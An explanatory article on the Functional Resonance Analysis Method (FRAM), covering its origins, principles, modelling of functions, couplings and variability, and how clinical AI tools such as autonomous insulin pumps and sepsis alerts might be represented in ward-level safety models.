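# The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) for clinical systems that contain AI

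## What FRAM is and why it has been proposed for clinical AI

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way of modelling how people, organisations and machines get work done together. An analyst describes an activity, such as giving a drug on a hospital ward, as a set of linked functions, asks how each function varies from day to day, and traces how those variations combine to produce good or bad outcomes. The psychologist Erik Hollnagel devised the method to study accidents. Analysts first used it mostly in aviation, and later in hospitals and elsewhere. More recently, safety researchers have proposed using it to describe the setting in which a clinical AI system will have to work. Few published studies have so far included an AI tool in a clinical FRAM model, so the case for doing so rests largely on argument and on findings from FRAM studies of hospital work in general.

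### Where the system ends

Anyone who wants to show that a medical AI system is safe must first decide what the system includes. The University of York's guidance for developers of healthcare AI, *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, describes breast-cancer screening software in two ways. The software can be seen as a tool that takes in a set of mammograms and outputs a likelihood of malignancy, or as part of a clinical team, working alongside radiologists, nurses, patient records and other devices. Most developers so far have used the narrower description, because a well-defined task keeps complexity down.

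For one thing, the narrow description leaves out where the images come from. Performance tends to drop quickly when software trained on patients in one country's health system is used in another's. Preston, Sujan and Habli (2025), in *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments*, cite a similar result for skin lesions. An AI tool classified them more accurately than clinicians did when the images resembled its training data, but did significantly worse on images from outside that set. A developer might be able to deal with this without widening the boundary much, by stating which patients the images must come from and testing the software on those patients.

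The wider boundary matters more for what happens after the software produces a likelihood. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram. If software replaces the second reader, somebody has to settle disagreements between the software and the first reader, who may also read differently knowing that a machine comes next. The software's accuracy figure does not measure these effects. Preston and colleagues add that hospitals may leave it unclear who is responsible for a tool once it is in use, so that hazards go unnoticed, and that autonomous equipment in intensive care could take nurses away from the bedside.

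The reviewers also looked back at 22 projects on AI, robots and autonomous machines that a York-based programme had supported, in fields from farming to space. They judged that only one, on AI in ambulance response, had applied a method for understanding the wider work system. That count looks slightly low, since their list also includes a medication project that studied the clinical system rather than the technology, and whose team wrote the York guidance. Even two out of 22 is very few, but the reviewers were applying a standard that many of the projects were never intended to meet.

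The University of York recommends FRAM for the wider description because it moves attention from what a system is to what it does. In FRAM, a function is an activity, or set of activities, needed to produce a certain outcome, whoever or whatever performs it. *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method* (Hollnagel, 2018) gives as examples triaging a patient, an emergency room's treatment of incoming patients, and the work of a washing machine or an "intelligent" assistant. An analyst can therefore describe a nurse's check and an algorithm's output in the same terms, within one model, and ask what each needs from the other. For example, an autonomous infusion pump has software that adjusts a drug dose within set limits without a clinician ordering each change. The analyst would ask how the pump communicates with nurses, doctors and the electronic record, as well as whether it can control a patient's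 blood sugar. The university bases its recommendation on this kind of reasoning and does not offer a comparison between developers who used FRAM and developers who did not.

### From accident model to analysis method

The idea behind FRAM is older than the method. In a 1983 reflection on "human error", Hollnagel argued that a theory of action must explain correct performance and mistakes by the same mechanisms, since correct performance is the rule. *Framing the FRAM* (Patriarca, Di Gravio and colleagues, 2020), a literature review that Hollnagel co-wrote, dates the deliberate development of the method from around 2000 and its first published description from 2004. The acronym then stood for Functional Resonance Accident Model. Hollnagel had started from safety research, which at that time was concerned with accidents.

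*From FRAM (Functional Resonance Accident Model) to FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method)* (Hollnagel, 2008), a set of lecture slides, compares the accident model with older ones. In the domino model of 1930, an injury is the end of a fixed sequence of events, and one prevents it by finding and removing a cause. In the Swiss cheese model of 1990, unsafe acts combine with weaknesses already hidden in the organisation, and one prevents accidents by strengthening the barriers against them. Hollnagel's own model attributes accidents to unexpected combinations of normal variation, and one prevents them by monitoring and damping that variation. His example is the maintenance of a jackscrew that moves part of an aircraft's tail. The work includes lubricating the jackscrew, checking it for play, replacing it when the play is excessive, and overseeing the maintenance, and a high workload is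 among the ordinary conditions of the job.

Hollnagel's 2012 book established the present name, Functional Resonance Analysis Method, though the 2008 slides already used both names. Patriarca and colleagues credit the change to early meetings of FRAM's users, who call themselves the FRAMily and have met every year since 2007. Discussions there convinced them that FRAM was a method rather than a model, and that it could be used for complex work in general. Furniss, Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *Using FRAM to explore sources of performance variability in intravenous infusion administration*, describe how this broadened FRAM's purpose. The 2004 version dealt with how functions amplify one another until things get out of control, whereas the 2012 version covers wanted as well as unwanted variation. An analyst can now look for variation worth encouraging, and can study an ordinary week in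 which nothing went wrong.

Calling FRAM a method rather than a model is also a claim about its assumptions. Hollnagel argues that most methods of analysis assume a model of how systems work, such as causes leading to effects or higher levels governing lower ones, and that the analyst fits the case to it. With FRAM, he argues, the analyst starts without such a model and produces one only through the analysis. This seems a little too strong, because FRAM already includes a view of how work happens. Its users describe each function by six features (its input, output, preconditions, resources, control and time) and expect outcomes to come from combinations of everyday variations, although Hollnagel allows that a different set of features would be possible.

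### Work-as-imagined and work-as-done

Work-as-imagined is work as rules and designers describe it, while work-as-done is work as staff carry it out. *Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) describes a gap between the two at a Danish hospital. Staff on a medical ward believed that intensive care was sending them patients who had not recovered enough to be moved safely. Intensive care staff believed that the ward did not prepare well enough to receive them. A draft guideline intended to settle the disagreement called for a doctor and a nurse from each department to meet at short notice.

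The guideline was well written and looked ready for use. Clinicians from both departments then spent an hour and a half turning it into a FRAM model with nine functions. The model showed that the discharge date, the care plan and the briefing of the ward staff all depended on the meeting. The meeting depended on somebody having already gathered data on the patient's condition and reconciled the drugs. The clinicians concluded that such a meeting was unrealistic and decided to look for other solutions. They also noticed that none of the nine functions served the guideline's main purpose, which was to make patients and relatives feel secure about the transfer. These findings rest on the clinicians' judgement, but they were the ones who would have had to hold the meeting.

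Designers of machines can make the same mistake as writers of guidelines. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* (2026), a study of wound care after surgery, used FRAM because technical development often follows the procedure in textbooks and policies, while clinical staff adapt what they do to the situation. The University of York's *1.1.3 Defining the operating environment* advises AI developers to base their operating scenarios on work-as-done. If a tool is built for work-as-imagined, the remaining work still has to be done. Lisanne Bainbridge observed in 1983 that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator through automation still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not think how to automate.

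### Safety-I and Safety-II

If work-as-done always differs from the rules and usually turns out well, then departures from the rules cannot be the whole explanation of harm. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on healthcare (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), uses this point to distinguish two definitions of safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe when as few things as possible go wrong. Investigators look for the part that failed, whether a device, a procedure or a person, and repair it or put a barrier around it. People look like a hazard because they vary more than any other component. Under Safety-II, a system is safe when as many things as possible go right. Investigators study how ordinary work succeeds, and they see people as the resource that lets the system cope with changing conditions. The white paper reports that things go wrong for a few per cent of hospital patients,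 or up to 10 per cent on some ways of counting, so an organisation that investigates only those cases learns little about the care that goes well.

Drug orders show the difference in practice. In the English intensive care unit that Furniss and colleagues studied, a doctor should ideally write a full prescription before a nurse gives a drug. In an emergency, the doctor may give the order aloud and do the paperwork afterwards. A Safety-I reviewer would probably count the spoken order as a deviation and try to make such orders less frequent. A Safety-II reviewer would first ask what spoken orders achieve. They allow treatment to start when the patient cannot wait, whereas written orders give the nurse details to work from and leave a clear record. Banning spoken orders would remove a source of error, but it would also remove the means of acting quickly.

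The white paper generalises from cases like this one. If the same adjustments produce both good and bad outcomes, an organisation that suppresses them will lose some of the good outcomes too. Health care is especially exposed to this problem because hospitals often cannot postpone treatment when conditions are poor, whereas airlines can cancel flights. Staff also cannot follow every rule. Hollnagel and colleagues mention health systems with more than 2,000 policies technically in force, and guidelines of fifty pages or more on common complaints such as headache. A doctor who read such guidelines in full for each patient would have almost no time left for care.

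These are arguments and illustrations, and they show Safety-I at its least flexible. Furniss and colleagues, who are sympathetic, grant that the contrast may be an oversimplification, since many safety projects address several vulnerabilities at once instead of looking for a single root cause. The white paper presents the two views as complementary. It says that most adverse events are simple enough for the familiar methods and that a growing number are not, but it gives no figures for either. A hospital that adopts FRAM has no reason on these grounds to stop investigating its incidents.

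### The four principles

Hollnagel bases FRAM on four principles, all of which were already in the 2008 slides. One of them, the principle of equivalence, is that success and failure come about in much the same way. People act to get an acceptable result and nearly always do, but the same way of acting occasionally produces a bad one. Hollnagel often quotes the physicist Ernst Mach, who wrote that knowledge and error "flow from the same mental sources". An analyst who wants to understand a failed drug administration should therefore first find out how drug administration normally succeeds. In 2008 Hollnagel still explained failure as the temporary or permanent absence of the ability to anticipate risks and respond to them, which seems to make failure different in kind from success. In the 2018 guide, both outcomes come from the ability to adjust, and the adjustments sometimes go wrong.

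The principle of approximate adjustments explains why they miss. No procedure specifies work completely, so staff fit what they do to the time, people, tools and information they have. Because these are limited and uncertain, the fit is approximate. It is usually close enough, because people know what to expect from one another and compensate. Managers and whole organisations adjust in the same way as individuals at the bedside. The result is performance variability, the ordinary differences in how people or machines carry out a function and in what it delivers.

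According to the principle of emergence, the variability of a single function is rarely large enough to cause an accident, or even to count as a malfunction. But several small variations can combine to produce a disproportionately large effect, and an investigator may find that no component failed. Hollnagel and colleagues give everyday examples of conditions that might contribute, such as a nurse having a headache, a doctor's daughter getting married, or two adjoining departments arguing over resources that day. These conditions are temporary, so the investigator has to reconstruct them and cannot expect to eliminate them, although it may be possible to control the circumstances in which they arise.

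The fourth principle, functional resonance, gives the method its name and describes how the variations combine. A physical structure swings more widely at some frequencies than at others, and small pushes at the right frequency can build up into a large movement. The 2008 slides use the example of London's Millennium Bridge, which opened on 10 June 2000 and closed two days later because it swayed severely as people walked across it, although no single pedestrian was doing anything unusual. Similarly, ordinary variations in several functions may reinforce one another when they coincide, until the effect is unexpectedly large, whether good or bad. They may also damp one another. Resonance is only an analogy here, and FRAM analysts do not measure frequencies. But Hollnagel thinks that the combinations, like physical resonance, are not pure chance, because people behave with some regularity even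 when they respond to surprises. An analyst can therefore hope to anticipate some of them.

An analysis has four steps. The analyst identifies and describes the functions; describes how they vary, in general and in particular situations; works out where the variations could combine; and recommends ways to monitor and manage them, by damping some and strengthening others. *Introduction to FRAM*, a page on the method's own website, also gives the number of steps as four but lists five, because it adds a check that the model is complete and consistent. Hollnagel's guide concentrates on the first two steps, covers the third briefly, and omits the fourth as beyond the basics.

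## How a clinical system is divided into functions and couplings

### Setting the scope

Before identifying functions, the first of Hollnagel's four steps, an analyst has to decide which activity to model and for what purpose. In *Participatory design of an improvement intervention for the primary care management*, McNab, Freestone and colleagues (2018) set out to improve how services in one Scottish health board dealt with patients who might have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They included the receptionists and telephone nurses who arrange an assessment as well as the clinicians who carry it out. In *Implementing structured follow-up of neonatal and paediatric patients*, Bos, Roorda and colleagues (2022) studied follow-up clinics at an Amsterdam children's hospital and kept to three organisational questions: how the clinics collected data, who was responsible for what,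 and how results fed back into decisions. A study of the medical content of the same appointments would have needed different functions.

The scope of the model is provisional. Hollnagel points out that the boundaries of most systems follow their structure, such as a ward or a department, but the work may depend on things outside. If nurses on a ward programme their pumps from a drug list that the pharmacy maintains, the model has to include some of the pharmacy's work, even if the analyst meant to study only the ward. For an AI tool, it therefore seems sensible to start from the clinical activity, such as keeping a patient's blood sugar in range, and add the tool to the model where the activity needs it.

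### Naming the functions

An analyst can start with any function and list the functions in any order. Hollnagel suggests listing four to six main functions before going into the details of any, because a team that starts with details easily gets lost in them. For an infusion in the English unit that Furniss and colleagues studied, the main functions might be to order the medication, load the pump, programme the pump, connect the line, start the pump and monitor the patient.

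The name of each function is a verb or verb phrase, so "infusion pump" and "drug library" are not functions. In Hollnagel's teaching example, a cup of instant noodles, he replaces the tempting name "instructions" with "read the instructions", which makes the analyst ask what somebody does with the instructions.

The verb in a function's name does not specify who or what performs the function. In the English unit, nurses programme the pumps by hand. ECRI, an American organisation that assesses medical devices, recommended in its 2019 list of technology hazards that hospitals programme pumps automatically where they can, to avoid typing errors. A nurse must still verify the settings before starting the infusion. In a FRAM model of the automated version, the analyst keeps the function "programme the infusion pump" in the same place, now performed by a machine, and adds a function called "verify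 the settings". If the analyst had named the original function "nurse types in the rate", automation would have removed it from the model, making it harder to see what else the nurse had contributed.

The analyst records each function's performer in a separate description, as a role rather than a named person, and labels the function as human, technological or organisational. Hollnagel calls these labels a practical convenience with no deep theory behind them, but they affect what the analyst assumes about variability.

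### The six aspects of one function

The table describes "programme the infusion pump" by its six aspects, as Hollnagel defines them. The entries are illustrative and draw on practice in the English unit, where nurses set a rate, a time and a dose. They do not come from a published model.

| Aspect | Definition | Example | Function at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What the function transforms, or the signal that starts it | Infusion order | Order the medication |
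| Output | The result of the function, as a change of state | Programmed pump | Start the pump |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts, without being the signal to start | Loaded syringe or bag | Load the pump |
| Resource | What the function needs or uses up while it is under way | Nurse's skill with this pump | Train the staff |
| Control | What supervises or regulates the function so that it produces the intended output | Dose limits | Maintain the drug library |
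| Time | Any way in which timing affects the function | Hour when the next dose is due | Plan the patient's infusions |

Analysts name functions with verbs because they are activities, and aspects with nouns because they are states or things. The dose limits come from the pump's drug library. According to *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, such a library holds standard concentrations, safe dose ranges and durations for the drugs a hospital has chosen, and the pump alerts the user to settings outside them.

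An analyst does not have to fill in all six aspects. Hollnagel requires at least one input and one output for each function under study, and lets the team decide which other aspects are relevant. But he warns that a model with only inputs and outputs is an ordinary flow chart. The analyst uses the other four aspects to record such things as a trained nurse, a dose limit or a missed hour.

### Telling the aspects apart

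Analysts often confuse inputs with preconditions. Hollnagel's rule is that an input can start a function and a precondition cannot. ICAO's *Safety Risk Management Methodologies (SRM)* (2024), guidance from the United Nations aviation agency, has the same rule. To apply it, analysts can ask one of Hollnagel's interview questions: what signals that you can begin? If a nurse says the order is the signal to programme a pump, the order is the input and the loaded syringe is a precondition. A nurse who collects several orders and programmes each pump once the syringe is in place might say the loaded syringe is the signal, and it would then be an input too.

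In urgent treatment, the nurse may act on a spoken order. If the analyst enters the written prescription as the only input, no emergency infusion can start in the model, so the analyst has to include the spoken order as an alternative. Hollnagel says that whether an item counts as an input or a precondition is not necessarily critical, as long as it is somewhere in the model. That is reasonable for a diagram that people discuss together.

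Preconditions also overlap with resources. *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements* (McMillan, 2026), a study of infusions in a British veterinary hospital, gives an accurate body weight as a precondition for calculating a dose. By Hollnagel's definitions, the weight looks more like a resource, or perhaps an input, because the person calculating the dose uses it throughout, whereas a precondition matters only before the function starts. Hollnagel divides resources into those that a function consumes, such as blood plasma in a transfusion, and "execution conditions", such as a skill, which only have to be present.

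Hollnagel defines resources and controls but gives no comparable test for telling them apart. In McNab and colleagues' example of a clinical assessment, the thermometer and stethoscope are resources and the guideline is a control. Software is harder to place, since Hollnagel lists "software" among the resources and "a program (an algorithm)" among the controls. A workable test, which goes slightly beyond his text, is whether the item helps to do the work or constrains how it is done. A drug library can do both. Its stored concentrations save the nurse a calculation, and its limits restrict the doses the nurse can enter without a warning. The analyst can give the function "maintain the drug library" two outputs, one supplying a resource and the other a control.

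Controls need not be written down. Hollnagel also counts as controls what colleagues and managers expect, and what people imagine others expect of them. An analyst who lists only procedures will miss these.

### Couplings

Analysts link functions in a FRAM model by naming their aspects rather than by drawing the links directly. A coupling exists wherever the output of one function has the same name as another function's input, precondition, resource, control or time. In a simple example from McNab and colleagues, the function "book appointment" has the output "appointment booked", which is a precondition of "perform clinical assessment".

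For each function under study, the analyst must identify which functions supply its aspects and which use its outputs. This can reveal missing functions. In the noodle example, none of the original functions supplied the waiting time of two to three minutes, so Hollnagel added "read the instructions". Similarly, an analyst who enters dose limits as a control has to ask who sets them, and so finds "maintain the drug library". A function can depend on many outputs, and each output can supply several functions.

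A coupling is a dependence, and Hollnagel insists that it is not a cause. An order starts the programming of a pump, but how well the programming goes also depends on the nurse's skill, the dose limits, the time available and conditions on the ward.

In any coupling, the upstream function supplies the output and the downstream function receives it. The same function can be both. For example, "programme the infusion pump" is downstream of "order the medication" and upstream of "start the pump". Couplings can also form a loop. Monitoring is at first downstream of programming, but it becomes upstream when a nurse changes the rate because of a blood test. ICAO and Hollnagel both treat "upstream" and "downstream" as relative for this reason, and an analyst can determine the order only for a particular situation.

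### Where the model stops

A model could grow forever if every aspect needed a source and every source had aspects of its own. Hollnagel's stopping rule separates foreground functions from background functions. A foreground function is one under study, whose variability may affect the outcome. A background function only supplies the foreground functions or receives something from them, and the analyst assumes it stays constant during the activity. It needs no further description, so the model ends there. If a background function turns out to vary in a way that matters, the analyst moves it to the foreground and describes what it depends on.

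A factor that stays constant can still be inadequate. Hollnagel notes that staff competence may be stable during a task but insufficient, and that an instruction may be stable but wrong.

Researchers separate foreground from background functions in different ways. Bos and colleagues put a function in the foreground if it related to one of their three organisational questions. McNab and colleagues had 14 foreground and 17 background functions, and the group planning improvements considered only ten of the background functions. The group left out "manage staff capacity" because an intervention was unlikely to change it. Yet McNab and colleagues also describe how a shortage of telephone staff can delay the handling of requests, so by Hollnagel's rule staff capacity arguably belonged in the foreground. Furniss and colleagues call the division in their own diagram "fairly arbitrary". A function's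 place in the background of a FRAM model is therefore not evidence that somebody found it to be stable.

### Models and instantiations

A FRAM model contains all the couplings that could occur, while an instantiation contains only those active in one situation, such as a past accident or a scenario a designer wants to examine. For example, a model of infusions might include both spoken and written orders. In an instantiation for a patient in cardiac arrest, the spoken order starts the infusion and the coupling from the written prescription is inactive. In one for a routine antibiotic, the written prescription starts the infusion, and the time of the last dose also matters.

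Hedqvist, Praetorius and colleagues (2024) used instantiations in *Entangled in complexity* to study how patients with complex needs leave hospital in Sweden. They composed two patient scenarios from observations and interviews and examined each with their existing FRAM model of the discharge process. The patients were composites, which protects real patients' privacy but also means that the researchers chose which difficulties to combine.

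Hollnagel usually uses "instantiation" to mean the whole event of an accident. ICAO compares instantiations to the frames of a film, with a separate one for each state the system passes through, so an analyst following ICAO would count several where Hollnagel might count one.

### Gathering and checking the data

Hollnagel considers the people who do the work the best source of information, and recommends interviewing them at their workplace after reading the relevant rules and job descriptions. His questions are about routine work, such as what staff do if a piece of equipment is missing and what they normally take for granted. He avoids asking about failures because staff may then leave out the ordinary habits that the analyst most needs to know.

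Most of the clinical studies combine several sources. Hedqvist and colleagues read 11 laws, guidelines and local procedures, used them to decide whom to observe and what to ask, and then spent 86 hours watching staff and meetings. They used interviews to find out the reasons for what they had seen. Furniss and colleagues held roughly monthly workshops from September 2018 to May 2019, with two walks through the process and demonstrations of the pumps. McMillan compared written procedures with an online survey that 45 of about 100 staff completed. A survey is quick and can be anonymous, but the researcher cannot follow up a vague answer or see a habit that staff no longer notice.

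The researchers then have to turn this material into functions. McNab and colleagues recorded and transcribed 15 interviews with 22 people. One author, a local family doctor, treated each function as a theme, marked the passages that referred to it, and searched them for inputs, resources and the other aspects. The other authors checked the results and settled disagreements by discussion. Bos and colleagues took notes in the clinics on a template that already asked for functions, aspects and dependencies. This makes coding easier but may lead an observer to overlook anything that does not fit the template.

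Hollnagel advises showing the model to people who know the activity but did not help build it. McNab and colleagues asked a workshop of six local clinicians and managers to validate their model. Bos and colleagues held a session with each of three departments, and the only resulting change of content was to separate two kinds of patient questionnaire in the surgical clinic. This may mean that the models were accurate, or that staff found a finished diagram hard to challenge. In Furniss and colleagues' study, the clinicians who described the work were also authors, which should reduce factual mistakes but does not provide the outside view Hollnagel recommends.

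### The FRAM Model Visualiser

Most of these teams drew their models with the FRAM Model Visualiser, a free program. Hollnagel and Hill (2020) explain how it works in *Instructions for use of the FRAM Model Visualiser (FMV)*. The analyst types in the functions and their aspects, and the program shows each function as a hexagon with one aspect at each corner. When two aspects of different functions have the same name, it draws a line between them. It puts a red ring around any aspect that has no match. It also treats any function with only outputs or only inputs as a background function and shades it grey. A function that the analyst has not yet described will therefore look the same as one that the analyst judged to be stable.

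The program couples functions by matching text and does not check the model against the ward's work. A misspelling or a stray space is enough to break a coupling, and the program may join two aspects that were left blank. A model without red rings is formally complete, but it may still describe the work wrongly.

For instantiations, an analyst can click through the functions and couplings in the order they become active, and play the sequence back to a group. A paid version adds the FRAM Model Interpreter, which works through the model in cycles. By default, it activates a function once all its inputs and other aspects are present. The choice between input and precondition does matter here, because the analyst can set the interpreter to ignore a precondition but not an input. Hollnagel and Hill warn that the interpreter commonly gets stuck at feedback loops, where each function needs the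 other's output before it can activate. A pump that adjusts insulin according to blood sugar creates such a loop, because the insulin also affects blood sugar, and the analyst would have to change the interpreter's settings by hand.

### Representing an AI tool

Hollnagel's guide has no worked example of an AI tool, so what follows is reasoning from his general rules.

An autonomous infusion pump might read a patient's blood sugar, calculate an insulin dose, display it, and alert a nurse when something is wrong. An analyst could enter this as one function, "adjust the insulin dose", or as four. Hollnagel says that there is no single correct level of description, and that an analyst can break a foreground function down if it may vary significantly. It also seems useful to check whether the parts are coupled to different functions outside the pump. Reading the blood sugar may depend on a nurse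 taking a blood sample. The display informs doctors on their round, and the alert is an input to the nurse's response. If the analyst enters only one function, a late blood sample and an ignored alert attach to the same hexagon, and it is difficult to trace what each one affects.

The same test shows when to stop dividing a function. Splitting "calculate the dose" into the stages of a neural network would add nothing if no person or device on the ward supplies or uses the intermediate results. An analyst who wants both the detailed and the combined view can build the four functions and collapse them into one with the paid version of the Visualiser.

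Many AI tools only advise, and their advice can serve as different aspects of a function depending on how it is used. A sepsis warning is an input to "assess the patient" if it brings the doctor to the bedside, a resource if the doctor consults the risk score along with other findings, and a control if hospital policy requires the doctor to act on it. Designers and staff may disagree about which it is. McNab and colleagues note that the algorithm Scottish telephone nurses use to assess callers could count as a control, but one nurse told them that "it's only a guide" and described asking other questions and having the caller hold the phone close so that the nurse could hear the patient's breathing.

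The training of the AI model is harder to classify as foreground or background. Hollnagel treats writing an instruction as a background function because the instruction stays the same while somebody follows it, but over a longer period its writing and maintenance can become the subject of the study. By analogy, training is a background function in a FRAM model of one infusion if the software does not learn during use. If the pump keeps learning from the patient, that learning is part of the activity and belongs in the foreground. Software updates would usually be in the background for a single infusion and in the foreground for a study of a year's use.

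A stable tool may still give poor doses if its developers trained it on patients unlike those in the hospital, and an analyst who leaves training in the background has no reason to look into it. If the study is meant to establish whether the tool suits local patients, training and the choice of data should be in the foreground.

"Monitor the model" is too vague a name for a function because it covers two activities. A nurse who watches the pump's decisions at the bedside can change the outcome of that infusion, so the nurse's monitoring is a foreground function. A hospital committee's review of the tool's accuracy every few months can be a background function in the same FRAM model, unless the committee can change the dose limits or withdraw the tool during treatment.

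There may also be no work-as-done to observe. *Current status and future outlook of artificial intelligence and automation* (Ibrahim, Elkomy and colleagues, 2026), a review of infusion technology, reports that most AI-enabled infusion systems are still prototypes. A model of a ward with such a pump will then combine functions that researchers have observed with functions that designers have only imagined. The Visualiser lets an analyst colour the edges of the hexagons, and giving the imagined functions their own colour would show clinicians which parts of the model nobody has yet seen in practice.

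## How variability is described and how it combines

The second step of a FRAM analysis is to describe how the functions vary. Hollnagel focuses on each function's output, because variation that does not change the output cannot affect another function. If a nurse prepares syringes in a different order every day but always has the right one ready on time, the analyst can ignore the order.

### Where variability comes from

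According to Hollnagel, a function's output can vary because of the function itself, its surroundings, or what upstream functions supply. For example, a nurse may enter a patient's blood sugar in the electronic record later than usual because the nurse is tired, which is internal to the function. The cause may instead be in the surroundings, such as colleagues who don't treat prompt entry as important, or conflicting rules like those Furniss and colleagues studied in the English intensive care unit. The delay may also begin upstream, if the laboratory sent the result late. An analyst who wants to reduce the delay needs to know its source, because reminding nurses to be prompt will not help if the laboratory is causing it.

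Machines and organisations vary for the same kinds of reasons. A pump's parts wear out, its sensors may be faulty, and staff may use it in conditions its designers did not allow for. An organisation's work depends on how well its people communicate and how readily junior staff challenge senior staff, and on regulation, commercial pressure and the supply of spare parts.

Hollnagel regards variation in upstream functions as the main source of variability in any particular situation. It is also the only source that a FRAM diagram shows directly, as couplings. The analyst notes other sources, such as fatigue or peer pressure, in the written description of a function, so someone looking only at the diagram will miss them. *A FRAM Glossary*, a page on the method's website, offers a partial solution by representing working conditions as background functions. For example, the analyst could add "staff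 the ward", whose output is a resource for every function that needs a nurse.

Hollnagel (2013) judged the surroundings more systematically in *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, a report for Sweden's radiation safety authority. The report covered two reactor units at the Ringhals nuclear plant that had merged their organisations. Hollnagel rated each of eleven working conditions, such as training, communication and time pressure, as adequate, inadequate or unpredictable. For planning, he rated four as inadequate in the period shortly after the merger. Under his rules, a single inadequate condition makes a function's variability noticeable, and inadequate training or too little time makes it high. He therefore concluded that planning might vary a great deal.

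He offered these ratings as an illustration. In a hospital, the same rules would probably mark almost every human function as variable, because few wards have enough staff, time and training all at once. That may well be true, but it would not help an analyst decide which functions to look at first.

Healthcare researchers use the word "variability" inconsistently. *Building a functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) in healthcare* (Luijcks, Bazuin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 68 studies and found 39 that mentioned variability in outputs or couplings. Thirteen of these used the word for variation in a function that affected other functions, ten for variation within a function without mentioning any effect, and four for differences in how different people acted. The other twelve used various other definitions. Two studies that both call drug administration highly variable may therefore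 mean different things. Under Hollnagel's definition, differences between nurses matter only if they change what the next function receives.

### Timing, precision and the longer list

Hollnagel offers a simple and a detailed way to describe an output and recommends starting with the simple one, which covers timing and precision. An output may come too early, on time, too late or not at all, and it may be precise, acceptable or imprecise. A precise output meets the needs of the downstream function, and an acceptable one is usable after some adjustment. An imprecise one is incomplete, wrong or ambiguous, so whoever receives it has to interpret or check it first.

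Whether an output is precise enough depends on who receives it. A message that a patient's blood sugar is "a bit high" may be precise enough for a nurse deciding which patient to see next, but it is too vague for a doctor setting an insulin dose.

*A FRAM Glossary* lists ten dimensions for describing variability in detail: timing, duration, distance, direction, magnitude, speed, force, object, quantity and sequence. An infusion can run at the wrong speed, continue for too long or deliver the wrong quantity. It can also go to the wrong patient (object) or start before a drug that should have come first (sequence). Distance and direction would matter more for a surgical robot than for a pump. An analyst using all ten dimensions is less likely to overlook a kind of variation, but would have 200 entries to consider for 20 functions with one output each. Hollnagel says that FRAM remains mostly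 qualitative because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers, although some analysts have tried scoring it.

Information that was accurate but is now out of date is awkward to describe in terms of either timing or precision. A blood sugar result from 12:30 is still a correct record of the patient's level at that time. If the next result reaches the record late, the analyst would describe the output of "enter the result" as too late. Software that meanwhile calculates a dose from the 12:30 result is using an imprecise value, because it may no longer match the patient's current level. The analyst has to examine the coupling between the two functions to notice that lateness in the first has caused imprecision in the second.

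All this describes potential variability, or what might happen under different conditions. Actual variability is what an analyst would expect in a particular instantiation, such as a night shift with two nurses absent. Hollnagel advises starting with potential variability so that a single scenario does not narrow the analyst's view. He looks for combined effects only in instantiations, where the analyst knows which functions are active and in what order.

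### Whether technology is stable

Hollnagel gives default assumptions about how each type of function varies. Human functions vary often and widely, since people respond quickly to events and to one another. Organisational functions change slowly, but the changes can be large. The analyst treats technological functions as stable unless there is reason to believe otherwise, because designers intend machines to be predictable.

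The assumption about technology rests on what *A FRAM Glossary* calls the bimodal principle. A technical component either works or has failed, whereas people do better or worse without ever failing completely. The glossary acknowledges that systems with software can freeze, work intermittently or drift slowly, but says the principle still holds because each component is bimodal and the system as a whole is merely too complicated to describe adequately. This does not help much with a machine-learning tool, whose processor and code may work exactly as designed while its predictions become less accurate. An analyst who checked only for failed components would miss that decline.

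A tool's output can shift because the patients change. The University of York describes a drop in performance when unchanged software moves to a different health system. The same could happen within one hospital if its mix of patients changed, perhaps too slowly for anyone to notice. In Hollnagel's terms, this variation comes from outside the function.

The quality of the input can change much faster. If staff draw a blood sample from a line that also carries glucose, the glucose reading will be too high, but the next sample may be fine. The output of a tool that depends on such samples will vary as often as the work of the staff who draw them.

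An alert threshold affects timing. Suppose a patient's blood sugar is falling by 2 millimoles per litre (mmol/L) every hour. A tool that alerts the nurse at 5.0 mmol/L gives half an hour more warning than one that alerts at 4.0. The hospital may choose the threshold, in which case the variation comes from an organisational function that rarely changes but affects every patient when it does.

A software update is different because it alters the function itself, so the tool may afterwards respond differently to the same data. Between updates, software that does not learn during use and has no random element always gives the same output for the same input, which cannot be expected of a nurse. In this narrow sense, Hollnagel's assumption is correct. But the same consistency means that the tool will act on a bad result every time unless its designers have built in a check, whereas a nurse might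 notice that the result looked odd and repeat the test.

In a clinical FRAM model, it seems safer to treat a machine-learning tool's output as variable until someone has checked it with local patients and data. This is consistent with Hollnagel's assumption that a machine's potential variability does not appear while the machine operates under nominal conditions, meaning those it was designed for. For a machine-learning tool, those conditions include patients like the ones in its training data.

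### How couplings change variability

If a blood result arrives 20 minutes late and the nurse gives the next dose 20 minutes late, the coupling has passed the variation on unchanged. If the doctor who must approve the dose has left for an operation in the meantime, the patient may wait two hours, and a small variation becomes a large one. If the nurse did not need the result for another half hour, the delay has no effect.

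Hollnagel relates these effects to the quality of the upstream output. A precise output does not add to the variability of the downstream function and may reduce it. An acceptable output may increase variability, because the receiver has to adjust. An imprecise output can increase it further by using time and resources the receiver needed for something else. For example, a nurse who has to phone a doctor about an illegible order will be late for the next patient, even if the order turns out to be right.

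The effect also depends on which aspect of the downstream function receives the output. In Hollnagel's example from the nuclear plant, if a plan is an input or a precondition, a late plan delays the activity that depends on it. If the plan is a control, a wrong plan leads people to carry out the activity incorrectly. Hollnagel adds that people sometimes go ahead without a precondition, in which case the activity is on time but may go less well. Similar reasoning applies to resources and time. Staff who lack a resource, such as a particular pump, may substitute one they know less well, and wrong information about time can lead them to give a correct dose at the wrong hour.

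The designer of an autonomous infusion pump can sometimes choose which aspect of the dose calculation a blood result belongs to. If each new result is the input that starts the calculation, a late result means a late dose. If the calculation runs on a schedule and uses the latest result in the record as a resource, the dose is on time but may be based on old data. The second design replaces a timing problem with a precision problem, which staff may find harder to spot because nothing on the ward appears late.

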